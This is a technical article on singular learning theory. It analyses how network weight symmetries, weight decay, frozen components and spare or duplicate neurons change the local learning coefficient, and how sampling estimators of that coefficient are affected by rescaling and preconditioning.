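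After LayerNorm the entries of x sum to zero, so the inputs span only d − 1 dimensions and λ is m/2 lower than md/2. Adding a number c to every entry of one row of W changes that row's output by c times the sum of the entries of x, which is zero, so the output stays the same. This holds for each of the m rows at every weight setting, so the symmetry is generic and the reduction is present before training. RMSNorm puts its outputs on a sphere, which spans all d dimensions, so λ remains md/2.

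Chun extends the theorem to inputs on a plane that does not pass through the origin, such as the outputs of softmax, whose entries sum to 1. A layer without a bias then has no extra symmetry. If the layer has a bias, adding c to every weight in a row and subtracting c from that row's bias leaves the output unchanged, and λ again falls by m/2. Many LayerNorm implementations add a learned shift after normalising, which generally moves the plane off the origin, so λ then falls by m/2 only if the next layer has a bias.

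To test the theorem, Chun trained single linear layers on 2,000 inputs and estimated λ by sampling. With d = 12 and m between 2 and 8, the drop in λ after LayerNorm was consistent with m/2, and with m = 4 it stayed near 2 for input dimensions from 6 to 18. With RMSNorm, the drop was about zero throughout. At m = 10, the predicted drop was 5, but the median estimate was 3.68, with a standard deviation of 2.07. Some runs clustered near 3 and others between 7 and 8, which Chun attributes to a failure of the estimator.

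Another experiment, with d = 5 and m = 4, compared unconstrained inputs with inputs on chosen surfaces. The estimated learning coefficient was 12.05 for unconstrained inputs and 9.94 for inputs on a flat plane through the origin. According to the theorem, the exact values are 10 and 8, so both estimates are about 2 too high. The errors nearly cancel in the subtraction, which gives 2.11 instead of 2. Three curved surfaces gave estimates within 0.15 of the unconstrained one.

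Part of the result carries over to deep networks without further proof. If a change to W leaves Wx the same for every input, the rest of the network is unaffected, so each matrix that takes LayerNorm's output as input lowers the upper bound on the whole network's learning coefficient by m/2. For a matrix with 3,072 outputs and 768 inputs, the reduction is 1,536 out of about 1.18 million. Chun conjectures that the coefficient of each such matrix falls by exactly this amount when the other weights are frozen. None of the experiments used a network with more than one layer.

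### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss, usually a small constant β times the sum of the squared weights. For the two-weight ReLU neuron with excess loss (wq − θ)², the penalised loss is

(wq − θ)² + β·(w² + q²).

Rescaling preserves wq but not w² + q², so the loss is no longer constant along the valley wq = θ. If β is below θ, the only minimum with positive w is at w = q = √(θ − β). The second derivative there is 4(θ − β) in the direction where w and q grow together, and 4β in the direction where one grows as the other shrinks. Both are positive, so the minimum is isolated and λ = 1 instead of 1/2. This is true for any positive β, but the smaller β is, the smaller the tolerance ε must be before the volume follows the new exponent.

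*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same effect in networks that compress a vector with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. When each matrix is a single weight, the minima form a hyperbola if there is no penalty. A weak penalty reduces them to two isolated points, and a strong one leaves only the origin. With larger matrices, an r × r change of basis M preserves the sum of squared weights for all weights only if M is a rotation or a reflection. The symmetry group therefore shrinks from r² dimensions to r(r − 1)/2.

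| Generic symmetry | Dimensions without a penalty | Dimensions with the penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of h ReLU neurons | h | 0 |
| Change of basis between linear maps | r² | r(r − 1)/2 |
| Query-key pair with rotary embedding | r | r/2 |
| Adding a constant to each of m rows after LayerNorm | m | 0 |

In the 144-head transformer without rotary embeddings, the attention symmetries fall from 1,179,648 dimensions to 580,608, which raises the ceiling by almost 300,000. In the network with 100 ReLU neurons, the ceiling returns to 550, the same as for tanh. A penalty with a different strength for each hidden coordinate also breaks the rotations. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) reports that, with such a penalty, only reflections remain at the global minima of linear autoencoders.

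*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) points out that weight decay removes all flatness in linear regression, because it shifts every eigenvalue of the Hessian upward by the same amount. In a network with rotation symmetry, some flat directions survive because the penalty also moves the minimum. At the new minimum, the unpenalised loss curves downward along the rotations by exactly as much as the penalty curves upward.

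These results assume that the penalty is a fixed term in the average loss. It then contributes n·β·|w|² to the exponent of the posterior, which confines the weights more tightly as the number of samples n grows. A Gaussian prior of fixed strength γ contributes γ·|w|²/2, regardless of n. For the ReLU neuron, the posterior's width across the valley scales as n^(−1/2) in both cases. Its length along the valley is roughly constant under the fixed prior, but scales as n^(−1/2) under the fixed penalty. The free energy therefore grows as ½·log n with the prior and as log n with the penalty, so only the penalty changes λ. Accordingly, Graziani's theorem holds for any smooth prior that is positive on the allowed region, including a Gaussian.

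Whether a penalty counts as a prior can depend on whether the loss is a sum or an average over data points. Kunin and colleagues interpret their penalty as a Gaussian prior, which is correct because their loss is a sum, and the sum outweighs a penalty of fixed size as the dataset grows.

For a network trained with weight decay, one can measure λ with or without the penalty in the loss. Leaving the penalty out keeps the rescaling symmetry, but λ is defined only at a minimum, and training stopped at wq = θ − β, where the unpenalised loss still has a nonzero slope. Including the penalty makes the trained weights a minimum but breaks the symmetry. Including it for only one of the two networks being compared introduces a spurious difference of 1/2 per ReLU neuron between their ceilings.

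### Collapsed orbits

If a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, multiplying or dividing them by α changes nothing. The neuron's orbit under rescaling is then a single point instead of a curve, so the derivation of the offset fails. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, exclude such points from the region where they divide out symmetries. They also list neurons with zeros on just one side as cases where more transformations leave the weights unchanged. This list is too broad, because rescaling still changes the weights on the nonzero side.

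For a single dead neuron, the ceiling on λ still holds, but it needs a different argument. If the outgoing weights stay at zero and the incoming weights become small but nonzero, the network computes the same function. The orbit is now a curve, so the ceiling applies. Such points exist arbitrarily close to the collapsed point, so any neighbourhood of the collapsed point contains a neighbourhood of one of them. The low-loss volume near the collapsed point therefore can't shrink faster than the volume near that neighbour, so λ can't be higher at the collapsed point than at the neighbour.

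No such argument protects the ceiling when rotations collapse under weight decay. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, study linear networks with a fixed penalty in the loss. When the penalty is strong, the minimum of a network with one hidden layer has all weights at zero. As the penalty weakens, the product of the two matrices gains rank one step at a time, and each step corresponds to learning one more direction in the data. At a minimum of rank r with d hidden neurons, they count

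r(d − r) + r(r − 1)/2

flat directions, all due to rotations. The all-zero minimum has none, because rotating zero gives zero.

A network with 3 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 3 outputs has 60 weights. Except at the penalty strengths where the rank changes, the loss rises quadratically in every direction that isn't flat, so λ is 30 minus half the number of flat directions.

| Rank of the learned map | Flat directions | λ of the penalised loss |
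|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 9 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 |

The coefficient falls as the network learns more, so treating a lower λ as a sign of a simpler function would rank these four networks backwards. The architecture and the group are the same in every row, and only the dimension of the orbits differs. Without the penalty, a full-rank solution has 51-dimensional orbits and λ = 4.5.

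With one hidden layer, minima of different rank occur at different penalty strengths. Ladewig and colleagues show that they can coexist at the same strength when the network has two or more hidden layers. The offset can therefore fail to cancel even between two solutions to the same training problem.

Training can also reach collapsed points and stay there. *Symmetry Leads to Structured Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) proves that when two groups of weights have a rescaling symmetry and both are zero, the gradient on them is zero, so gradient descent never moves them. For any other values of those weights, a sufficiently strong weight decay gives the all-zero state a lower loss. Ziyin also finds that large gradient noise favours such states. High learning rates and small batches increase gradient noise, so in comparisons like the one on ResNet18 it makes sense to check for dead neurons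 before treating the orbits as equal.

### Frozen weights

Researchers also measure λ for one part of a network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) defines a weight-refined LLC, in which only the weights of a chosen component can vary and all others stay fixed at their trained values. Here λ is the volume exponent in the space of that component's weights, so any symmetry that requires changing a fixed weight no longer applies.

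For the two-weight ReLU neuron, freezing q leaves (wq − θ)² as a function of w alone, and λ = 1/2. Freezing w instead also gives λ = 1/2. These two values add up to 1, but the whole neuron has λ = 1/2.

The excess is the same for a neuron with more weights. Suppose it has a incoming weights, counting the bias, and b outgoing weights, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction except along the rescaling curve. With the outgoing side frozen, all a incoming directions raise the loss, so λ = a/2. With the incoming side frozen, λ = b/2. With both sides free, rescaling removes one direction, and

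λ = (a + b − 1)/2 = a/2 + b/2 − 1/2.

The two refined coefficients add up to 1/2 more than the neuron's own coefficient because both count the neuron's overall strength, which can be adjusted through either the incoming or the outgoing weights. For the 100-neuron ReLU network at its ceiling, the incoming weights have a coefficient of 500, the outgoing weights have 50, and the whole network has 500.

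The excess disappears if one side is zero. In the three-weight network with target zero and b = 0, freezing b makes the loss constant in a, so the incoming side has coefficient 0. The outgoing side and the whole network both have coefficient 1/2. Because b = 0, rescaling changes only the incoming weights, so freezing the outgoing weight doesn't break the rescaling symmetry.

The discrepancy is larger in attention heads. Measuring the query matrix with the key matrix frozen breaks the change-of-basis symmetry, and so does the reverse. Without rotary embeddings, the sum of the two coefficients can exceed the pair's coefficient by r²/2, which is 2,048 for r = 64. If the component contains all four matrices of a head, the symmetries inside the head remain intact. Heads of the same shape then have the same offset, which cancels between them but generally not between a head and a layer of neurons.

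*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) treats the choice of allowed weight changes more generally. Rewriting the same changes in other coordinates, or adding coordinates that have no effect, preserves the local dimension, but allowing a different set of changes can alter it. For addition modulo p, two choices with identical predictions differ in dimension by a factor of p².

Wang and colleagues also define a data-refined LLC, which uses a different data distribution from the one in training. Changing the distribution keeps every generic symmetry of the network, because these symmetries preserve the output on all inputs. But it can add flat directions if the new data are less varied. By Chun's theorem, the coefficient of a linear layer with m outputs falls by m/2 for each input dimension that the new data do not span.

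## Do estimates of the coefficient respect the symmetry?

The exact coefficient has the same value everywhere on the orbit of a generic symmetry. But researchers rarely know the exact coefficient of a trained network, so they estimate it with a sampler. The sampler's behaviour depends on ordinary distances in weight space, and rescaling a neuron changes those distances. Two networks with the same function and the same exact coefficient can therefore get different estimates.

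### The sampling estimator

The standard method, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes it, starts at the trained weights w\* and repeatedly takes a noisy step:

Δw = (η/2)·[−nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ·(w\* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance η

Here η is the step size and L_B is the loss on a small random batch of data. The first term moves the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards w\* with strength γ, and the noise keeps them from settling. The factor β = 1/log n scales down the loss, so the weights spread more widely than they would under the ordinary posterior. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With many small steps, it visits weights with a density approximately proportional to exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − γ|w − w\*|²/2), where L_n is the loss on the n training samples.

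After discarding the early steps, one averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at w\* and multiplies by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ·(average of L_n(w) − L_n(w\*))

The factor nβ comes from the volume law. When m = 1, the volume of weights with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the sampler multiplies this by e^(−nβε). The average of ε under the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ.

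This argument does not account for the pull. *The Local Learning Coefficient* conjectures that the estimator still converges to λ under suitable conditions on γ, but leaves the proof and the exact conditions to future work. The evidence comes from experiments on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where estimates with γ = 1 came close to the learning coefficients given by theory.

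### How the pull affects the estimate

Suppose that the loss rises as K = ½·h·u² in some direction u, where h is the curvature. The sampler's density in that direction is proportional to exp(−(nβh + γ)·u²/2), a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average of K is h/2 times this variance, so the direction contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. It contributes ½ to the exact coefficient for any positive h. The estimate comes close to ½ when nβh is much larger than γ, drops to ¼ when they are equal, and approaches zero when nβh is much smaller. In effect, the pull sets a curvature threshold of γ/(nβ), and the estimator treats directions well below it as flat.

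In the two-weight valley K = (wq − 1)² from earlier, λ is ½ at every point (α, 1/α), but the curvature h across the valley varies. It is 2(α² + 1/α²), which is 4 at α = 1 and about 200 at α = 10. No other direction is curved, so h is also the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all the curvatures. With 60,000 samples, nβ is about 5,450, and at γ = 1 both points give estimates indistinguishable from ½. With 100 samples and γ = 100, the estimate is 0.23 at α = 1 and 0.49 at α = 10.

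Rescaling this two-weight neuron away from α = 1 only makes its valley steeper. In a neuron with several inputs, some directions become flatter. Extend the earlier three-weight network to ten inputs, so that K = |b·a − t|² with ten incoming weights a, one outgoing weight b and a target t of length 1. The exact coefficient is 5. At a = αt and b = 1/α, turning a away from t gives nine directions with curvature 2/α², and one further direction has curvature 2(α² + 1/α²). With 60,000 samples, the quadratic approximation gives these estimates:

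| α | Trace of the Hessian | Estimate, γ = 1 | Estimate, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 5.00 | 4.96 |
| 10 | 200 | 4.96 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2.85 | 0.55 |

All three networks compute the same function. Rescaling by 10 has almost the same effect on the estimate as making the pull a hundred times stronger, because the nine flatter directions depend only on the product α²γ.

### Step size and chain length

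The table assumes a perfect sampler, but a real one takes a limited number of steps of finite size. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies u by 1 − c and adds noise, where c = η(nβh + γ)/2. If c exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the chain becomes unstable. If c is very small, the weights take about 1/(2c) steps to reach 63% of their final variance, and a shorter chain underestimates the coefficient.

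In the two-weight valley with 60,000 samples, γ = 1 and η = 10⁻⁵, c is 0.11 at α = 1, and the estimate is about 0.53. At α = 10, c is 5.5 and the chain is unstable. A smaller step size makes it stable but slows the sampler in flatter directions. In the ten-input neuron at α = 10, the steepest direction is about 10,000 times as curved as the nine flatter ones. Even at the largest stable step size, the chain takes about 2,500 steps to reach 63% of its final variance along those nine directions.

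Chains in practice can be shorter than that. *The Local Learning Coefficient* lists γ = 100, η = 10⁻⁵ and chains of 400 steps for the digit classifier with λ estimated at about 1,000. By the formulas above, a direction with curvature 0.05 contributes about 0.28 by the end of such a chain, instead of 0.5.

The same paper calls the step size the most important setting. It recommends running the chain until the loss stops rising, using an acceptance test from exact sampling methods to detect numerical error, and keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong. A larger γ pulls the chain more strongly toward w\*. This prevents it from drifting to weights with lower loss, which would give a negative estimate, but the pull can also outweigh the loss gradient.

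### The objection from sharp minima

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge a popular explanation of why neural networks generalise, that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Multiplying a ReLU network's first layer by α and dividing its second by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second's by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has equivalent weights at which the Hessian is arbitrarily large, even though the network computes the same function and so generalises equally well.

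Measuring flatness by volume fails in the opposite way. Dinh and colleagues consider the largest connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a fixed ε of its value at the minimum. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region extends along the whole orbit whenever both layers are nonzero, so its volume is infinite and all such minima are equally flat.

The exact LLC avoids both problems because it uses the volume inside a small ball, which is finite, and keeps only the exponent of ε. In the two-weight valley, a small ball of radius r contains a stretch of valley of length 2r. The low-loss area in the ball is about 2.8·r·√ε at α = 1 and 0.4·r·√ε at α = 10, so the sharper point has a seventh of the area but the same exponent, ½.

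The estimator samples weights whose excess loss is typically around λ/(nβ) rather than taking the limit ε → 0, so the estimate still depends somewhat on α. For any fixed α, this dependence disappears as the amount of data grows. In the ten-input neuron with α = 100 and γ = 1, about eight million samples would bring the estimate within 1% of 5. But for any fixed number of samples, the error becomes large again if α is large enough. The objection is therefore wrong about λ but partly right about λ̂.

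This affects how to interpret an experiment on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks of squaring neurons on modular addition and tracked the LLC estimate and the trace of the Hessian. The two rose and fell together until the networks generalised, after which the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the representation was becoming simpler while the remaining directions sharpened. They may be right, but in the table above, rescaling alone also raises the trace and lowers the estimate. Squaring neurons have a rescaling symmetry too, and weight decay, which these networks used, moves weights along its orbits. Repeating the measurement after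 rescaling every checkpoint to a common standard would distinguish the two explanations.

### The rescaling test of 2024

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator on a small ReLU network. They rescaled two adjacent layers by α and varied α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant within statistical error.

The sampler in this test had a preconditioner, a matrix A that gives each weight its own step size. Furman and Lau set A by hand from the known α, because the rescaled networks would otherwise have needed impractically small steps. If rescaling multiplies a weight by some factor, the matching entry of A is the square of that factor. The paper prints the entries the other way round, probably by mistake, since that choice would make the steps more uneven. With the right entries, rescaling the weights rescales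 the gradient and noise terms in exactly the same way. Apart from rounding, only the pull can then make the two chains differ.

So the hand-set preconditioner guarantees most of the agreement. The constant estimates indicate that the pull had little influence in this experiment and that the implementation worked, but they don't show that a sampler with default settings gives constant estimates. Someone comparing two separately trained networks has no known α from which to set A, and Furman and Lau note that in practice the sampler has to learn the preconditioner.

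### What adaptive preconditioning corrects

The usual way to learn the preconditioner comes from *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which takes its rule from the optimiser RMSProp. The sampler keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step size by the square root of the average.

RMSProp corrects for only part of a rescaling. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by α divides their gradients by α, so RMSProp multiplies their step sizes by α, but a full correction would multiply them by α². In the ten-input neuron, the ratio between the fastest and slowest directions falls from about α⁴ to about α². At α = 100, it falls from about 100 million to about 10,000, which is a large improvement but still far from invariance.

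RMSProp adjusts each weight separately. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that such a diagonal preconditioner can't fully even out curvature whose main directions are rotated relative to the weight axes. Rescaling a neuron acts along these axes, but changing the basis in an attention head mixes them. Plain SGLD is invariant under pure rotations because it treats all directions alike, but RMSProp is not.

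*Natural Langevin Dynamics for Neural Networks* (2017) reports that preconditioning with the full Fisher matrix makes the dynamics invariant to shifting or rescaling the activities of a network's units. However, the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is singular, so it must be adjusted before it can be inverted, and the adjustment can break the invariance.

None of these methods removes the effect of the pull. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) states the general result that a preconditioned Langevin process has the same long-run distribution as the plain one if it includes a correction term for how the preconditioner changes with the weights. Preconditioning changes how fast the sampler reaches its target distribution, which still contains γ|w − w\*|²/2. A perfect preconditioner would therefore leave the estimates in the table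 unchanged.

### Benchmarks and current practice

*From Global to Local* compares five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. Plain SGLD could give accurate estimates on average, but only at step sizes where a substantial share of its runs diverged. The RMSProp version and a similar one based on the Adam optimiser were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. They also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often, which matters more than absolute accuracy for comparisons. When the step size is too large, the RMSProp version fails conspicuously, whereas plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong estimates. The RMSProp version was also more consistent on attention heads in a small language model, although there are no exact coefficients for that model to check it against.

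The errors depend on how degenerate the minimum is. In smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at less degenerate minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it at the less degenerate minima, for reasons the paper can't explain. Either error exaggerates the difference in the coefficient between a more and a less degenerate minimum.

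The benchmark provides little evidence about large rescalings. The random changes of basis it applies to its networks scale any direction by a factor between about 0.6 and 1.6, a range chosen to keep the weights numerically stable. All five samplers also apply the same γ to every weight.

Other recent papers use similar methods. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) chose its sampler settings by matching the known coefficients of deep linear networks. It also found that RMSProp worked better than plain SGLD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses RMSProp-style preconditioning with a Gaussian pull.

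Settings still vary widely, even within one paper. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 and γ values of 1 and 5 across its experiments. Estimates made with different settings aren't directly comparable, so for ResNet18, *The Local Learning Coefficient* tuned the sampler once for each set of experiments and used the same settings for every checkpoint and run.

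### When equivalent networks get different estimates

Constant settings are necessary for a fair comparison, but they don't make the estimator invariant. In the table, γ and n are the same within each column, and the estimates still differ.

Only symmetries that change distances can create an apparent difference between estimates. Permutations and sign flips preserve distances and only relabel or negate weights, so they don't affect plain SGLD or RMSProp. Rotations don't affect plain SGLD. Rescalings, and changes of basis that stretch some directions, can create an apparent difference by moving curvatures below the threshold γ/(nβ), or by making the chain too slow or unstable at the chosen step size. Moderate rescalings have little effect if there is plenty of data, the pull is weak, and the chain is stable and long enough.

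Batch normalisation, which ResNet18 uses, lets a neuron's incoming weights grow without any compensating change elsewhere. Multiplying these weights by α divides the curvature of the loss with respect to them by α². Without weight decay, plain gradient steps on these weights are perpendicular to them, so their norm grows, usually faster at higher learning rates. Some of the drop in the LLC estimate at higher learning rates could therefore come from larger weight norms rather than a lower λ. Comparing weight norms across runs would be a first check.

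For ReLU neurons, a researcher can rescale each neuron before sampling so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. Two networks that differ only by rescaling then become identical, and their estimates agree up to sampling noise. With batch normalisation, the researcher can instead set each neuron's incoming weight vector to a fixed length. Another check is to rescale one network by factors such as 0.1 and 10 and repeat the estimate with the same settings. If the estimate changes by as much as the gap between the estimates for the two networks being compared, that gap is not yet evidence that their coefficients differ.

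## Which symmetries appear only at exceptional weights, and how far do they lower the coefficient?

A network has more symmetry than its architecture alone gives it when two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights, or when one neuron's outgoing weights are all zero. Weight settings like these form a set of zero volume, so a random initialisation lands on one with probability zero. The learning coefficient λ is often lower at these settings, and in small networks one can calculate the reduction without a sampler.

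### Every symmetry of a small ReLU network

In a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, Liam Carroll classified the symmetries of ReLU networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and one output. Such a network computes

f(x) = c + Σᵢ qᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Neuron i switches on along the line wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0, and the graph of f has a crease there. Two networks that compute the same function on the whole plane must have the same creases, and the creases almost determine the weights. Carroll assumes that the target needs all of its neurons and that each has its own crease line. If a network has exactly that many neurons, its only symmetries at a solution are permutation, rescaling and a reversal of orientation. If it has more, each extra neuron either has zero incoming or outgoing weights, or shares a crease line with a neuron that the target needs.

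Orientation reversal relies on the identity ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u. Negating a neuron's incoming weights and bias changes f by −qᵢ·(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). If the negated neurons satisfy Σ qᵢwᵢ = 0, the terms in x cancel and the output bias c can absorb the remaining constant. For example, with one input, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 and ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) are the same function.

The reversed weights are a finite distance from the original ones, so the reversal is discrete, like a permutation. The condition Σ qᵢwᵢ = 0 also makes no extra direction flat to leading order. A small change to neuron i's weights adds to f a function that is a tilted plane on the neuron's active side and zero on the other side. Suppose a combination of these functions and a constant were zero everywhere. Crossing one crease line adds or removes only that line's term, and the total stays at zero, so that term must be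 zero. With H neurons, each on its own crease line, the Jacobian therefore has rank 3H + 1. This is the highest rank that rescaling allows for 4H + 1 weights, so λ = (3H + 1)/2 whether or not the weighted sum vanishes.

Carroll's classification assumes that inputs can come from anywhere in the plane. If the inputs are bounded, a neuron's crease can lie outside their range, which creates symmetries over whole regions of weight space.

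### Unused neurons

Consider ReLU neurons without biases, each with p incoming and m outgoing weights, and an input distribution with full support. A used neuron has p + m weights and one rescaling symmetry, so it adds

(p + m − 1)/2

to λ. This assumes that small changes to different neurons affect the function in linearly independent ways. By the crease argument, that is true if no two neurons share a crease. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the coefficient of a ReLU network with one hidden layer as a sum over groups of neurons, and the formula agrees with this value when a group has one neuron.

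If the neuron's outgoing weights are zero but its incoming weights point in a direction no other neuron shares, only the outgoing weights affect the loss, as with the spare neuron added to a trained network earlier. The neuron therefore adds m/2 to λ. For p = 10 and m = 1, a used neuron adds 5 and an unused one adds 0.5. If 20 of the 100 neurons in the earlier ReLU network with 10 inputs and 1 output are unused in this way, λ is 80 × 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 410, compared with 500 when all are in use.

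Zeroing the incoming weights instead can have a very different effect. For a network with one ReLU neuron, incoming weights w, outgoing weights q, and a target of zero, the excess loss is proportional to |q|² times the average of ReLU(w·x)² over inputs x, so it lies between two constant multiples of |q|²·|w|².

| Weights of the single neuron | λ | λ for p = 10, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing zero, incoming nonzero | m/2 | 0.5 |
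| Incoming zero, outgoing nonzero | p/2 | 5 |
| All zero | the smaller of p/2 and m/2 | 0.5 |

A neuron with zero incoming weights has the same coefficient as a used one, 5, even though it contributes nothing to the output. Changing any of its ten incoming weights still raises the loss, and the one free direction is now the outgoing weight, which can change without affecting the loss, instead of rescaling. In a larger network, the neuron can add less than p/2 to the coefficient, because a neuron with tiny incoming weights can point in the same direction as another neuron and duplicate it.

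The coefficient also depends on the activation function. If the neuron outputs the k-th power of its total input, the excess loss is of order |q|²·|w|^(2k), and zero incoming weights give a coefficient of p/(2k). For a squaring neuron with ten inputs (k = 2, p = 10), the coefficient is 2.5. Graziani works out the case with one input and one output, where the smallest coefficient is 1/(2k) for a zero target and 1/2 for any other target the neuron can produce.

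### Duplicate neurons

Two tanh neurons with one input and no biases compute

f(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁x) + a₂·tanh(w₂x).

The network has four weights and no continuous generic symmetry, so λ is at most 2. λ equals 2 when the target needs both neurons, meaning that all four weights are nonzero and w₁ and w₂ differ in absolute value. The derivatives of f with respect to the four weights are then linearly independent functions, so the loss rises quadratically in every direction.

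Suppose instead the target is a·tanh(wx), with a and w nonzero, so one neuron is enough. In one solution, the first neuron matches the target and a₂ is zero, with w₂ different from 0, w and −w. The loss rises quadratically as a₁, w₁ or a₂ moves but does not change as w₂ moves, so λ = 3/2.

Another solution is to give both neurons the incoming weight w and to divide a between them, so that a₁ + a₂ = a. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be small changes to the two incoming weights. Expanding tanh around wx gives

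f − target = A·tanh(wx) + B·x·tanh′(wx) + ½·C·x²·tanh″(wx) + …

where

- A = a₁ + a₂ − a,
- B = a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂,
- C = a₁δ₁² + a₂δ₂².

The three functions of x are independent, so the excess loss behaves like A² + B² + C². Let u = δ₂ − δ₁ be the gap between the two incoming weights. When A and B are zero, C equals a₁a₂u²/a. If a₁ and a₂ are both nonzero, the excess loss therefore behaves like

A² + B² + u⁴,

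and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. The fourth coordinate, the division of a between the neurons, is free.

| Weights | Function computed | Free directions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons needed | two tanh terms | 0 | 2 |
| Spare neuron with a₂ = 0 and its own w₂ | a·tanh(wx) | 1 | 3/2 |
| Duplicates, w₁ = w₂ = w | a·tanh(wx) | 1 | 5/4 |

The network with a silent spare neuron and the network with duplicates compute the same function and have the same number of free directions. Their coefficients differ by 1/4 because pulling two duplicates apart, while keeping A and B at zero, raises the loss only as the fourth power of the gap. Ignoring constant factors, the posterior mass near the duplicates is larger by a factor of n^(1/4), which is about 16 for 60,000 samples.

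The two families of solutions meet where a₂ = 0 and w₂ = w. There the excess loss behaves like A² + B² + a₂²u⁴, and the product rule gives the last term a coefficient of 1/4, so λ is again 5/4. Along the family of silent spare neurons, λ is therefore 3/2 except where the spare neuron's incoming weight equals the used neuron's or its negative.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) shows that this pattern holds for every polynomial in two weights. At all but finitely many points of the zero set, the coefficient is the reciprocal of the exponent of the factor that vanishes. For a₂²u⁴, this gives 1/2 on the line a₂ = 0 and 1/4 on the line u = 0. An algorithm computes the coefficient at the remaining points, such as crossings, in a number of steps that grows at most quadratically with the polynomial's degree. No comparable method exists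 for large networks.

Duplicating a ReLU neuron also gives a lower coefficient than leaving the spare neuron silent, but the squared error grows as a different power of the separation between the duplicates. Consider two ReLU neurons with one input and biases, and a target that needs only one neuron. If each neuron has half the target's slope and their creases lie a distance δ to either side of the target's crease, the network's output differs from the target by a triangle of height δ/2 and width 2δ, whose average square scales as δ³. Separating the creases therefore contributes 1/3 to λ. The total slope and the weighted average position of the creases contribute 1/2 each, so λ = 4/3, compared with 3/2 when the spare neuron is silent.

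Aoyagi's formula gives 1 for this pair if the duplicates count as one group. Its proof divides the inputs into regions where each neuron is on or off and treats these regions as fixed while the weights change. The triangle exists only because the regions move. Treating them as fixed makes no difference for neurons with separate creases, since the δ³ term is small next to the quadratic ones, but for duplicates the formula gives only a lower bound.

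### Many spare neurons

In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and any number of spare neurons. The first part of the bound, half the rank of the Fisher information matrix, accounts for the needed neurons. The second part is half the answer to a packing problem, in which one fits as many items as possible into a limited capacity, smallest first, with fractions of an item allowed.

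For k spare tanh neurons with one input, one output and all weights zero, the budget is k, and the shop has one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on. The prices come from the Taylor series of tanh, which has only odd powers. Near zero, the spare neurons together add a multiple of

Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ^j

to the coefficient of x^j for each odd j. All of these sums must vanish for the function to stay the same, but a sum with a high power of the incoming weights is small anyway and constrains them less. Four spare neurons can buy the items at prices 1 and 3, so they add 2/2 = 1 to λ.

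If the spare neurons instead duplicate a needed neuron, the items require 2, 3, 4 and so on spare neurons, because the needed neuron's own two weights already account for A and B. A single spare neuron covers half of the item that requires 2 and adds 1/4, as in the calculation above.

| Spare neurons | Outgoing weights zero, incoming weights nonzero and distinct | All weights zero | Duplicates of one needed neuron |
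|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | at most 2.17 |

The table lists how much the spare neurons add to λ. The networks in each row compute the same function, and each spare neuron adds 1 to D/2. Spare neurons with outgoing weights of zero add 1/2 each to λ, provided their incoming weights all differ in absolute value from one another and from those of the needed neurons. If all their weights are zero, their total contribution grows only like half the square root of their number. Sixteen spare neurons can therefore add 8 or 2, depending on incoming weights that don't affect the output.

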